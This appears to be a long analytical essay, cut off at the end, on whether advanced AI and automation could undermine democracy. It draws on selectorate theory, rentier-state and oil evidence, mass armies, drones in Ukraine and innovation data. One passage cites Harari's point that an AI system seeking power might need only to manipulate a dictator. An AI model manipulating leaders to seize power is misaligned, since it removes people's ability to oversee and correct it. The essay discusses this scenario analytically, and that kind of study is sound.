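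AI could weaken an autocrat's reasons to correct mistakes. If surveillance lets a ruler find and arrest discontented people early, he has less need to deal with what made them angry. Elected leaders can also ignore bad news, but voters can then replace them. Goldstein and Salib think this power to remove leaders may become more valuable in the far future, when policy could be more uncertain and a dictator could live much longer and keep a bad policy in place all that time.

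In a later interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari also says that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to an AI system that tries to take power. Such a system might need to manipulate only the dictator, whereas one that manipulated an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. Dictatorships are also more vulnerable to mistaken AI advice, because a dictator who trusts the advice can act on it without persuading anyone else.

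## Will rulers still share power if they no longer need workers?

Even without a vote, ordinary people have long been able to pressure their rulers by revolting or by refusing to work, fight or pay taxes. The best-known theories of why elites share power depend on one of these two threats, and advanced AI could weaken both.

### Giving up power to prevent a revolution

When poor people get the vote, taxes on the rich usually rise. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich elites in the nineteenth century still gave them the vote because they feared revolution and had no other believable way to prevent it.

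Their model is a game between a rich elite and a poor majority, which repeats every year:

1. Both sides learn whether the poor could gain from a revolt this year.
2. The elite either gives everyone the vote for good, or keeps power and chooses a tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt.
4. If the poor have the vote and don't revolt, they choose the tax rate.

Suppose that 80 percent of people are poor and earn 10 a year, while the rest earn 60. The state taxes everyone at the same rate and divides the revenue equally. The rate can't go above 50 percent, because people would then switch to work that the state can't tax. At 50 percent, a poor person ends up with 15 a year and a rich person with 40. A revolt would destroy half the economy and let the poor divide the rest, giving each of them 12.5 a year and the rich nothing.

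If the elite offers to pay this tax while keeping power, it faces the commitment problem: the payments will stop in safe years, and a poor person's income will fall back to 10. The offer's value therefore depends on q, the chance that a revolt will be possible in any later year. If the poor give this year a weight of 10 percent and the future a weight of 90 percent, the offer is worth:

0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (q × 15 + (1 − q) × 10)

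If q is 20 percent, this comes to 11.4 a year, less than the 12.5 from a revolt, so the elite has to extend the vote. If q is 60 percent, the offer is worth 13.2 and the poor accept it. Frequent threats therefore make democracy less likely, because an elite that is often in danger will have to keep paying even if it doesn't extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, got a welfare state before real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

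There is good evidence that British politicians feared unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866 came shortly before the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. A rival explanation, that parties extended the vote to win elections, fits the 1867 reform poorly. The Conservatives passed it although the new voters were mostly in towns, where the party was weak, and then lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values better explain why women got the vote.

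Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratization, partly because countries where more civilians own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a weak test, since the unrest in Acemoglu and Robinson's cases came mostly from crowds, strikes and, in Germany, rebellious army units. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) raise a better objection in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. They point out that a real ruler can buy off some of the poor instead of making a deal with all of them.

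If AI surveillance and policing made revolt hopeless, q would fall to zero and an elite in this model would never have to offer anything. Goldstein and Salib think that may not happen, because new technology could also give ordinary people cheap and powerful weapons. Relying on those weapons to sustain democracy would be dangerous, since terrorists could get them too.

The model is less useful for predicting what happens to existing democracies, because it assumes that the vote can't be taken away once granted. The paper defends this simplification on the grounds that voters are hard to exclude once parties have formed, but AI could make excluding them easier.

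### The price of political support

Selectorate theory assumes that rulers want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the people whose support the ruler must keep. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, argue that the coalition's size determines whether the ruler buys support with private rewards or with public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone.

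Suppose a country has 10 million people and its leader has a budget of 100 million. The leader can divide the money among the coalition or spend it all on a public good worth 50 to each person:

| | Coalition of 1,000 | Coalition of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Private reward per supporter | 100,000 | 20 |
| Value of the public good per supporter | 50 | 50 |
| Better way to keep their support | Private rewards | Public good |

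The public good becomes the better choice for a leader once the coalition exceeds 2 million people. The leader with 1,000 supporters has no political reason to provide it, even though it would bring the population 500 million in benefits at a cost of 100 million.

A leader with a small coalition can also keep much of the money. Suppose all 10 million people can vote in a rigged election, but the leader needs only 1,000 supporters to stay in power. A rival offers each of them 100,000 this year to switch sides, or 100 million in total. Once in power, the rival will choose a permanent coalition of 1,000 from the whole population, so each supporter who switched will have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in it. A supporter who thinks ten years ahead will therefore stay loyal for slightly more than 10,000 a year. The leader can pay the coalition about 10 million and keep the other 90 million.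 In a democracy, a voter who switches sides has roughly an even chance of being in the next majority, so loyalty is much harder to buy.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those where he needed more got better access to health care and electricity. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone found a flaw in how the theory's main tests controlled for democracy. Siverson and Smith, two of the theory's originators, accepted this criticism but reported new tests that still supported the effect of coalition size. Arena and Nicoletti argue that the theory's core assumptions do not clearly predict that leaders will provide public goods. Under those assumptions, a leader with a large coalition may instead provide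 "club goods," which benefit a whole group of supporters but exclude everyone else.

Workers enter the theory through the government's budget. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write the limit on a leader's spending as:

R + N × r × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

On the left, R is revenue that requires little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid. The rest is tax from N people at rate r on their output, f(g), which rises when the government provides more public goods, g. On the right, p is the price of public goods, W is the number of people in the coalition, and z is the private reward each member gets.

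Like McGuire and Olson's autocrat, a leader with a tiny coalition will pay for schools if they bring in more tax than they cost. Suppose schools cost 10 million and raise workers' output by 40 million. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the leader gets 12 million back. If AI does most of the work and the schools raise output by only 5 million, the leader gets back 1.5 million and has no financial reason to build them. An elected leader who needs 5 million supporters still has to please them, wherever the government's revenue comes from. Automation is most dangerous for people whose rulers already have small coalitions or could shrink them without losing power.

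### A valley between industrialization and automation

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that industrialization gave elites less to lose from democracy and that automation could reverse this. Landowners had much to fear from poor voters, who could divide an estate into small farms that would still produce food. Dividing a car factory would ruin it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from public schools because they needed educated workers.

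Industrialization also made it harder for rulers to refuse democracy. Workers in cities could organize more easily than scattered farmers, a strike could stop production far beyond one factory, and states needed mass armies. Garfinkel suggests that we may be living in a short period, between industrialization and widespread automation, when conditions suit democracy unusually well.

If machines did nearly all the work, strikes would have little effect, and educating the public would no longer make elites richer. Many people might depend on welfare payments, and they could demand much larger ones without disrupting production. Democracy would then be a greater threat to elites, and they would risk less by ending it.

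Garfinkel adds that democracy's recent spread may not last, since other trends have reversed after two centuries, including the growth of democracy in ancient Greece. This is a reason not to assume democracy is permanent, but he gives only a few examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often such trends last. The economic argument is more informative because it identifies conditions we can check as AI spreads.

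Von Knebel's review reaches a similar conclusion and names large-scale automation and rising inequality as the greatest threats to democracy. It draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argued that elites tolerate democracy more easily when they can move their wealth abroad, because this limits how much voters can tax them. Oil wells can't move, so their owners have more reason to resist elections. AI falls in between because a company can copy a model to another country in hours but can't easily move a data center and its power supply.

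### What oil-rich states show

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it relies on income, such as oil revenue, that requires little work or tax from its citizens. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the comparison to AI, arguing that once AI can do people's jobs, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. They called this danger the "intelligence curse."

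*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because of elections, but also because states need human taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. AI could gradually replace all of them without anyone planning to seize power. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and AI police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws that few people could understand.

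Some of the evidence on oil supports this worry. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Oil-rich governments could keep taxes low and spend heavily on benefits and security forces.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied how governments respond to growing unrest, using an index of public goods that help people organize, such as civil liberties and access to radio. When unrest was growing in countries with the smallest coalitions, oil or aid income worth an extra 10 percent of GDP predicted a fall in this index of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. It had no significant effect in countries with large coalitions. But in small-coalition countries, oil predicted a similar fall when unrest was declining, which their theory did not predict. Oil may therefore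 reduce freedom for reasons other than fear of revolt.

Comparisons between countries can mislead because those with oil may have been autocratic anyway. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods, often from before they produced oil. They found that becoming dependent on oil or minerals did not make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only from the 1970s, when many governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and kept far more of the income.

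Oil discoveries offer another test, because a government can't just decide to find oil. Brausmann and Grieg studied more than 500 leaders and found that discoveries helped them stay in power. In their model, a discovery lets the leader build more military power than the opposition. Together, the studies suggest that oil helps existing autocrats survive, at least when the state controls the income. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is weaker.

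Norway is the best-known example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. It had strong courts, competitive elections and capable officials before it discovered a major field in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits heavily and saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Venezuela also held competitive elections while it depended on oil revenue, but its democracy broke down under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Competitive elections therefore don't guarantee that democracy will survive in a country that depends on oil.

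Norway is also an imperfect guide to AI, because its government still needs its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their earnings. If transformative AI replaced nearly all workers, a government would depend on its citizens much less than Norway's ever has.

People can lose political power without becoming poor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oman was very poor in 1970, when Sultan Qaboos took power during a rebellion. He spent oil money on roads, schools and hospitals, and Omanis became much healthier and richer, but they still can't vote their ruler out. The rebellion may have been one reason he spent this money, and future rulers with AI police might not face that pressure.

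### Would taxes on AI make the state independent?

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea of the rentier state. By his definition, most of a rentier state's income comes from abroad, and only a small part of the population is involved in earning it. A typical Gulf state owns the oil and sells it to foreigners, and needs few of its own citizens to do this. If private citizens own the AI, the state has to collect taxes from them. Goldstein and Salib argue that these owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike.

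They also argue that voters would act long before they starved. If AI took most jobs, a large majority would want redistribution, and a leader who needed that majority would have to provide it. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily, regulate it or take it over, because its owners would have very few votes. People could spend the redistributed money on what they wanted, so the economy would continue to serve human customers. Some could buy shares in AI companies, which would spread ownership further.

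This reply shows that a high tax on AI does not by itself turn a democracy into a Gulf monarchy. But it depends heavily on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib list four possibilities, which give ordinary people different amounts of economic leverage:

| Who owns most of the AI | Who could withhold revenue from the state | Economic leverage of most citizens |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Only the people who run its AI | Almost none |
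| A few companies | Their owners and managers | Little, unless they own shares with real control |
| A large part of the public | Millions of separate owners | Considerable, if they control the machines |
| AI agents that own themselves | The AI agents | Little, unless the agents need people |

Even broad ownership may give people less power than their work does now. Arresting a striking engineer doesn't give a government the engineer's work, but a government that seizes a data center may be able to keep it running, especially if AI can maintain it. Someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund can't switch anything off. Seizing property would discourage future investment, as Olson's stationary bandit understood, but a state that could build its own AI would worry less about that. Goldstein and Salib therefore go too far in claiming that it makes little difference whether the state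 taxes capital or labor.

Some countries could also meet Beblawi's definition. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centers, and the state controls much of the investment. If a country like this sold AI services mainly to foreign customers and needed few workers, it would closely resemble an oil exporter. The reply works better for a large democracy whose private companies sell mostly at home.

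By Boix's argument, the ease with which voters could take over an AI company gives its owners more reason to oppose democracy, since they can expect to lose their wealth under it. They could pay for lobbying and political campaigns long before voters acted, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth this way. Past democracies have redistributed less than simple models predict. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracy raises tax revenue but has no consistent effect on inequality. One possible reason is that rich people keep much of their influence after everyone gets the vote. Mass unemployment would probably create far more pressure for redistribution than any of those countries faced, so this record doesn't refute Goldstein and Salib, but it is a reason not to assume that redistribution is automatic.

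### Who can enforce the vote?

Voters can take over a company only if officials carry out the decision. In selectorate theory, an election creates a large winning coalition only when a leader who loses has to leave office. Today, a leader who ignores the result needs many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI did their work, the winning coalition could shrink to the few people who controlled the AI, even if the constitution stayed the same.

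Kuwait shows how weak a legislature can be when a ruler does not depend on it for income or force. Its elected parliament could question ministers and block laws, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government gets most of its revenue from oil, so it did not need parliament's help to collect taxes.

Elites may still have reasons to hold elections when the public is weak. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) models how competitive elections let members of the elite credibly share power with one another. Similarly, several AI companies and political factions might keep elections because each would fear permanent rule by one of the others. But that kind of democracy would not necessarily protect free speech or share wealth with the public. It also requires several groups within the elite to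 remain strong enough to resist the rest.

The case for acting early is therefore strong. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people whose power to revolt will soon fade should not settle for payments that the elite can stop later. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* argues that the institutions that let rulers misuse oil wealth also discourage those rulers from reforming. *Position* similarly argues that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

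A tax or a dividend is easier to reverse than a change in who holds power. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's highest court later ruled that the dividend depends on the legislature's yearly budget. Alaskans could still vote for candidates who promised to restore the full payment, but people who had lost effective voting rights would have no such remedy. Giving courts, legislatures and several independent bodies real control over AI police and weapons may therefore protect people better than promising them an income.

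### Do workers still have bargaining power?

So far, employers need people. Bonney and colleagues found that few American firms that use AI have cut jobs because of it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025).

Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs saw no similar fall. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the decline, although it remained after the study adjusted for firm-wide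 shocks. Even if AI caused all of it, employers would still depend heavily on experienced workers.

Labor's share of income is a broader measure of workers' position. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed at about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, but official figures for American businesses outside farming show it falling from around 63 percent in 2000 to around 54 percent in 2025. Most of that fall happened before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause, but workers are entering the AI period with a smaller share than they used to have.

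Some workers have used their remaining leverage to limit AI and automation. Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won rules on how studios can use AI in scripts. Dockworkers on America's East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in 2024 and later won a contract that bars fully automated port equipment. Both groups succeeded because employers could not yet replace them. But most workers don't belong to a union that could organize such a strike.

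Transformative AI also might not make human work worthless. Goldstein and Salib point out that people might still find well-paid work if AI systems were fully occupied with more valuable tasks, or if customers preferred a human nurse or teacher. But wages could fall below what people need to live on if AI and humans competed for scarce land and energy. Even well-paid workers would keep less political power if the state no longer needed to tax their wages.

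## Do democracies win wars, and would automated armies change that?

Rulers have needed ordinary people to fight as well as to work. The record of the past two centuries suggests that this need did not put democracies at a disadvantage, though many observers thought it would. The Union general William Tecumseh Sherman, for example, doubted that a democratic government could produce the discipline that separates an army from a mob.

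### The record since 1815

*Powerful Pacifists* (Lake 1992) found that democracies usually win their wars against autocracies. *Democracy and Victory* (Desch 2002) repeated the count with newer data, although Desch doubts that democracy is the reason. Democracies, defined as countries that scored at least 6 on the Polity scale, fought in 31 wars after 1815. They won 23 of the 28 that did not end in draws, or 82 percent. In a broader set of 51 wars, the more democratic side won 36, or 71 percent.

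Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, separated the countries that started a war from those that did not. Their data have 197 cases, each of which is one country in one war, and leave out draws:

| Regime | Wins when it started the war | Wins when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed regime | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Dictatorship | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

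Democracies did better in both columns, so being good at choosing winnable wars to start can't easily explain the whole difference. But the 93 percent figure is based on only 15 cases, so changing which outcomes count as wins in a few of them would change it a lot.

### Why democracies might win

Reiter and Stam argue that democracies win wars mainly because they choose them carefully. An elected leader who loses a war they started will probably lose office, so elected leaders mostly start wars they expect to win. A dictator can use repression to stay in power after a defeat, and so can gamble on a war with poor odds if the prize is large enough.

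Elected leaders may also have better information about their chances. Reiter's later defense of the theory, *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (2010), argues that a free press exposes bad plans and that generals in a democracy can give unwelcome advice without fear of punishment. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits this argument, since Vladimir Putin seems to have expected a quick collapse. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is harder to explain this way, because the United States had a free press and an elected opposition but still went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have.

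The other main explanation, which Reiter and Stam argue for, is that soldiers who grew up with individual rights show more initiative in battle, which helps when a plan fails and no senior officer is nearby.

Scholars disagree about whether wealth and allies help democracies win wars. Lake argues that autocratic governments extract more wealth from their societies, which leaves democracies with larger economies to draw on in wartime. Democracies may also borrow more cheaply, as Britain eventually did, and form larger alliances. Reiter and Stam tested the arguments that democracies win because they are wealthier and because they help one another, and rejected both. Desch also found only one war won by an alliance made up entirely of democracies, the 1956 attack on Egypt by Israel, Britain and France, and the United States then forced Israel to give back the land it had taken.

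### How much of the advantage survives its critics?

Desch's main objection is that most of these wars are poor tests. The Second World War counts as a democratic victory, but Germany suffered about three-quarters of its casualties on the eastern front, against the Soviet Union. In the Pacific war, the Allies produced 13 times as much iron and steel as Japan. In May and June 1940, when the two sides were about equally strong, Germany defeated France, Britain and their allies.

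Desch removed wars with lopsided strength, mixed alliances or very unequal stakes, along with a few other problem cases. That left 21 wars, of which the more democratic side won 12. If each side had an even chance of winning each war, the more democratic side would win at least 12 about a third of the time.

This is weaker evidence against democracy than it looks. If democracies choose weak opponents, the benefit of choosing carefully should appear in lopsided wars, which Desch excluded. Excluding them also weakened his statistical test. The estimated effect of democracy was nearly the same in the fair fights (0.0364) as in the full data (0.0359), and it stopped being statistically significant only because the smaller sample more than doubled the margin of error.

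Desch also calculated that democracy matters far less than military power, but his calculation compares units of very different sizes. For a country that starts a war, one more point on the democracy scale, which runs from -10 to 10, raises the chance of winning by about 2.7 percentage points. One more unit of power raises it by about 148 percentage points, but power is measured as a share between 0 and 1, so one unit is the difference between having none of the power and having all of it. By the same arithmetic, ten more points of democracy would raise the chance of winning by about 27 percentage points, and ten more percentage points of power would raise it by about 15.

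His point about a few unusual countries is harder to answer. Britain, Israel and the United States make up 56 percent of the most democratic cases and 75 percent of that group's victories. Britain won 81 percent of its wars after 1648, a count that includes wars it fought long before most Britons could vote. Being an island with rich trade and many allies may make it easier both to win wars and to become democratic.

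Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, showed that the result also depends on leaving out draws. When he included them, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, whether or not they had started the war. He counts Vietnam as one of the omitted draws. Lyndon Johnson's advisers knew that escalation would probably bring a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash among voters and destroy his program of social reforms.

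Reiter replies that Vietnam is an exception, and that in all five disputed cases he examined, including Vietnam, the decision to attack was popular and had the opposition's approval. He concedes that secrecy is a problem for the theory, because a government planning a surprise attack can't hold the open debate that is supposed to improve its judgment.

Choosing wars carefully may also help less than it used to. Lindley and Schildkraut found that countries of all kinds won more than 70 percent of the wars they started before 1900, but only about a third of those they started since 1945.

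Battles offer more data than wars. Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* compared the casualties of attackers and defenders in 223 twentieth-century battles. The more democratic side seemed to fight better until the analysis accounted for each country's schooling, recent military coups and main religion (a rough sign of culture). Democracy then appeared to make armies fight worse. With these factors included, the analysis explained 42 percent of the variation in casualties, up from 4 percent.

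If democracy produces schooling and loyal armies, it still helps on balance. Acemoglu and colleagues found that school enrollment rises after countries democratize, which supports the idea that it does. But the measure of culture rests on very few countries. Its two strongest results compare the United States with Japan and North Korea, and Israel with its Arab opponents.

Relations between a government and its army are probably the most convincing link between democracy and winning wars. A ruler who fears a coup may weaken the army by promoting loyal officers over good ones and keeping units from communicating with each other. Elected leaders have less reason to do this. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* describes a study by Vipin Narang and Caitlin Talmadge, who found that armies with a larger role in internal affairs are more likely to lose wars.

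The evidence is good enough to reject the old belief that democracies are bad at war. It does not show that holding elections itself makes countries win wars, and much of the record probably reflects wealth, geography and powerful allies. In battles fought from 1898 to 1987, the side with the more developed economy was usually more effective per soldier. Democratization raises income by perhaps 10 to 20 percent, so the extra income would add only modestly to military strength.

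### Mass armies and the vote

War may also have helped create democracy. A government that asks millions of people to risk their lives has to offer them something in return. According to von Knebel's review, the vote was a more credible offer than a promise of later benefits. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Britain's 1918 reform removed the property requirement for men and let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21.

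Mass armies became possible only in the nineteenth century. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies had to haul their food or take it from the surrounding land, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways solved this problem, and some states could then put a tenth of their population in uniform.

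Army size jumped after 1859, when France made the first major use of railways in a war, and fell after about 1970, as guided missiles made it possible to hit distant targets precisely. There was no similar jump after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army. Countries with more railway track also had larger armies. The evidence that missiles shrank armies is weaker, because countries that already wanted smaller armies may have chosen to buy missiles.

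These data cover soldiers and how states recruited them, so they show when rulers came to need millions of soldiers, but not whether rulers gave votes or anything else in return. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) presents a paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni in which elites respond to mass warfare by providing public goods, taking less for themselves and teaching people to identify with the nation, none of which requires an election.

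Several dictators raised huge armies without giving soldiers a real vote. Napoleon made conscription a permanent part of French life, though *Drafting the Great Army* describes how draft dodging soon hampered him. The Soviet Union mobilized more than 30 million people in the Second World War and held no free elections afterwards. Democracies also denied the vote to people who served. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the First World War, but Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until 1965. The Netherlands and Sweden stayed neutral in that war, yet they extended the vote in 1917 and 1918.

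*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, extends the argument over a much longer period. An armored horseman needed expensive equipment and years of training, so a small aristocracy could dominate everyone else. Guns were cheaper and easier to use, so numbers mattered more and ordinary people gained power. One reader objected that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the knights' dominance by about 1500, centuries before democracy became common. The railway evidence partly answers this, because governments could not use most men as soldiers until much later. Another reader pointed out that Athens relied on poorer citizens to row its warships, which would help explain why they had a say in government.

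Mass armies therefore gave rulers a reason to treat people better, and sometimes to let them vote, but organized pressure at home often determined whether people got the vote or only better treatment. The United States ended its draft in 1973, most of western Europe later did the same, and these countries remained democracies even as their armies shrank. But their governments still needed workers, taxpayers and some soldiers.

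### What drones have changed in Ukraine

Automation has gone far in the war in Ukraine without removing the need for soldiers. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, but that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Human pilots flew most of them, and both armies still needed infantry to hold ground. Ukraine lowered its draft age from 27 to 25 in 2024, while Russia paid large bonuses to recruits and brought in North Korean troops.

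Cheap drones have helped the weaker side in some battles. Ukraine had almost no navy left, yet it used sea drones and missiles to drive much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. In June 2025 it attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with more than 100 small drones it had smuggled into the country. But the weaker side is not always the more democratic one. The Houthis, an authoritarian movement in Yemen, used drones and missiles to disrupt shipping in the Red Sea despite months of American air strikes.

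Drones also make armies more dependent on factories and chips. Both sides in Ukraine have relied on Chinese parts, and China has tightened its export controls on them. A government with plenty of volunteers may still run out of motors and batteries. This favors the countries that can manufacture the most, and China, a closed autocracy, is the world's largest manufacturer.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

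AI was used differently in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause of that strike is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir told Outlook India in September that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had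 not released its findings by late November, so voters could not yet judge what went wrong, which is the problem with secrecy that Reiter concedes.

The war shows that AI can greatly speed up the choice of targets. It provides little evidence about whether democracies fight better, because the United States was already far stronger than Iran.

### What a mostly automated army would change

Automation could weaken the restraint that Reiter and Stam consider democracy's main advantage. They found that public support for a war falls as casualties rise. If machines do the fighting, a leader can start a risky war and lose fewer of the country's soldiers, and voters may pay less attention. Reiter and Stam also argue that democracies acting covertly behave more like other states and try more reckless ventures. Automated attacks would be easier to hide from the public than the deployment of a large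 army.

Autocrats would also gain from replacing human soldiers, who can desert or mutiny. In 1918 German sailors refused to sail for a final battle against Britain, and their revolt helped bring down the monarchy. A ruler whose machines always obeyed would no longer have to choose between a capable army and a loyal one, which could remove one of the main weaknesses of autocratic armies. The same obedience could help someone seize power at home. For now, autocrats depend on the engineers and officers who run these systems, and any of them might be disloyal.

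Individual soldiers' initiative might matter less too, though not necessarily soon. Small teams in Ukraine have constantly changed their drones and tactics as the enemy adapted, and this kind of fighting rewards the independence that Reiter and Stam attribute to democratic armies. That advantage would fade if AI could make these changes by itself.

Holding conquered territory may be the hardest task to automate. In the comments on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a defender of the essay argues that future occupiers will mostly want raw materials, and robots could guard the mines without the population's support. Another reader replies that no number of robots could do this if the local people were truly hostile, unless the occupier was willing to kill or expel them. Past occupiers usually needed local people to work and pay taxes, so they had a reason to keep them alive and reasonably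 cooperative. An occupier that could run the mines with machines would lose that reason.

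## Do open societies innovate more, and does the AI industry show it?

Whether automated armies favor democracies depends partly on who develops the best machines. Von Knebel argues that democracies have had better military technology because of their strength in research, but notes that scholars dispute whether democracies innovate more.

The claim that democracies innovate more is often called the Popper hypothesis, after Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people can criticize one another's ideas. In an open society, researchers can read what others have found and point out mistakes. If one company rejects an inventor's idea, the inventor can take it to another, and courts protect the inventor's profits if it succeeds.

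Soviet science supports this argument but also shows its limits. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology fell decades behind. But Stalin needed physicists to build nuclear weapons, and Soviet physics remained among the best in the world.

### Cross-country tests

Knutsen (2012), in *Democracy, Dictatorship and Technological Change*, modeled a dictator who wants both wealth and a long time in office. Restricting what people can say and read slows growth but makes the dictator safer, so the model predicts slower technological progress under dictatorship. In data from more than 100 countries, some of it going back to the nineteenth century, total factor productivity did grow faster in democracies. The 2015 journal version found the same after adjusting for fixed differences between countries and for the possibility that technology affects democracy.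 But Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear effect of democracy on productivity in their data since 1960.

Studies that use patents also have conflicting results. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) found that democracy increased patent and trademark applications in 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017), which covered 156 countries between 1964 and 2010, found that democracies were more innovative on average, but that becoming democratic had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their citations by later patents or their originality.

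Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, looked for an indirect effect in 121 countries from 2000 to 2010. They found one through press freedom. Each extra point on the Polity scale went with 0.931 more points of press freedom, and each point of press freedom went with about 0.5 percent more American patents. For a country that moves from -6 to 6 on the Polity scale, this gives:

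12 × 0.931 × 0.5 percent ≈ 6 percent more patents

However, democracy's other effects were negative and more than six times as large as this gain. The total effect was also negative, though not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. An 11-year period contains few changes of regime, so the negative result may not mean much, but the study does not clearly favor democracy.

The link with academic freedom looks stronger. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from data on 157 countries between 1900 and 2015, that a one-standard-deviation improvement in academic freedom increases patent applications by 41 percent and citations to those patents by 29 percent. Governments that leave universities alone may also fund them better, which could explain some of the link. Still, academic freedom can exist without full democracy, as it largely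 did in imperial Germany's universities, so it may matter more for invention than elections do.

### Why patent counts mislead

A patent for a new bottle cap counts as much as one for a new vaccine, and governments can inflate the totals. According to *How Innovation Shapes Financial Structure* (2025), the highest yearly count in any emerging economy was more than three times the highest in any advanced economy, although the average emerging economy had only a third as many patents as the average advanced economy. China and other fast-industrializing countries account for the extreme values. For years, Chinese local governments paid people to apply for patents.

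Researchers can avoid this problem by counting only patents granted in the United States, as Yoon and colleagues did. But companies mostly seek American patents for products they want to sell there, so this method would miss most Soviet inventions.

Funk and Owen-Smith studied 2.9 million American patents and found that the average patent had become less disruptive since the late 1970s, according to the literature review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). A disruptive patent replaces earlier work, so later inventors cite it without citing what came before. A country that doubles its patents therefore may not have doubled its innovation. Patent counts are even less useful in AI, because leading companies keep many of their best methods secret.

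### How repression can pay for innovation

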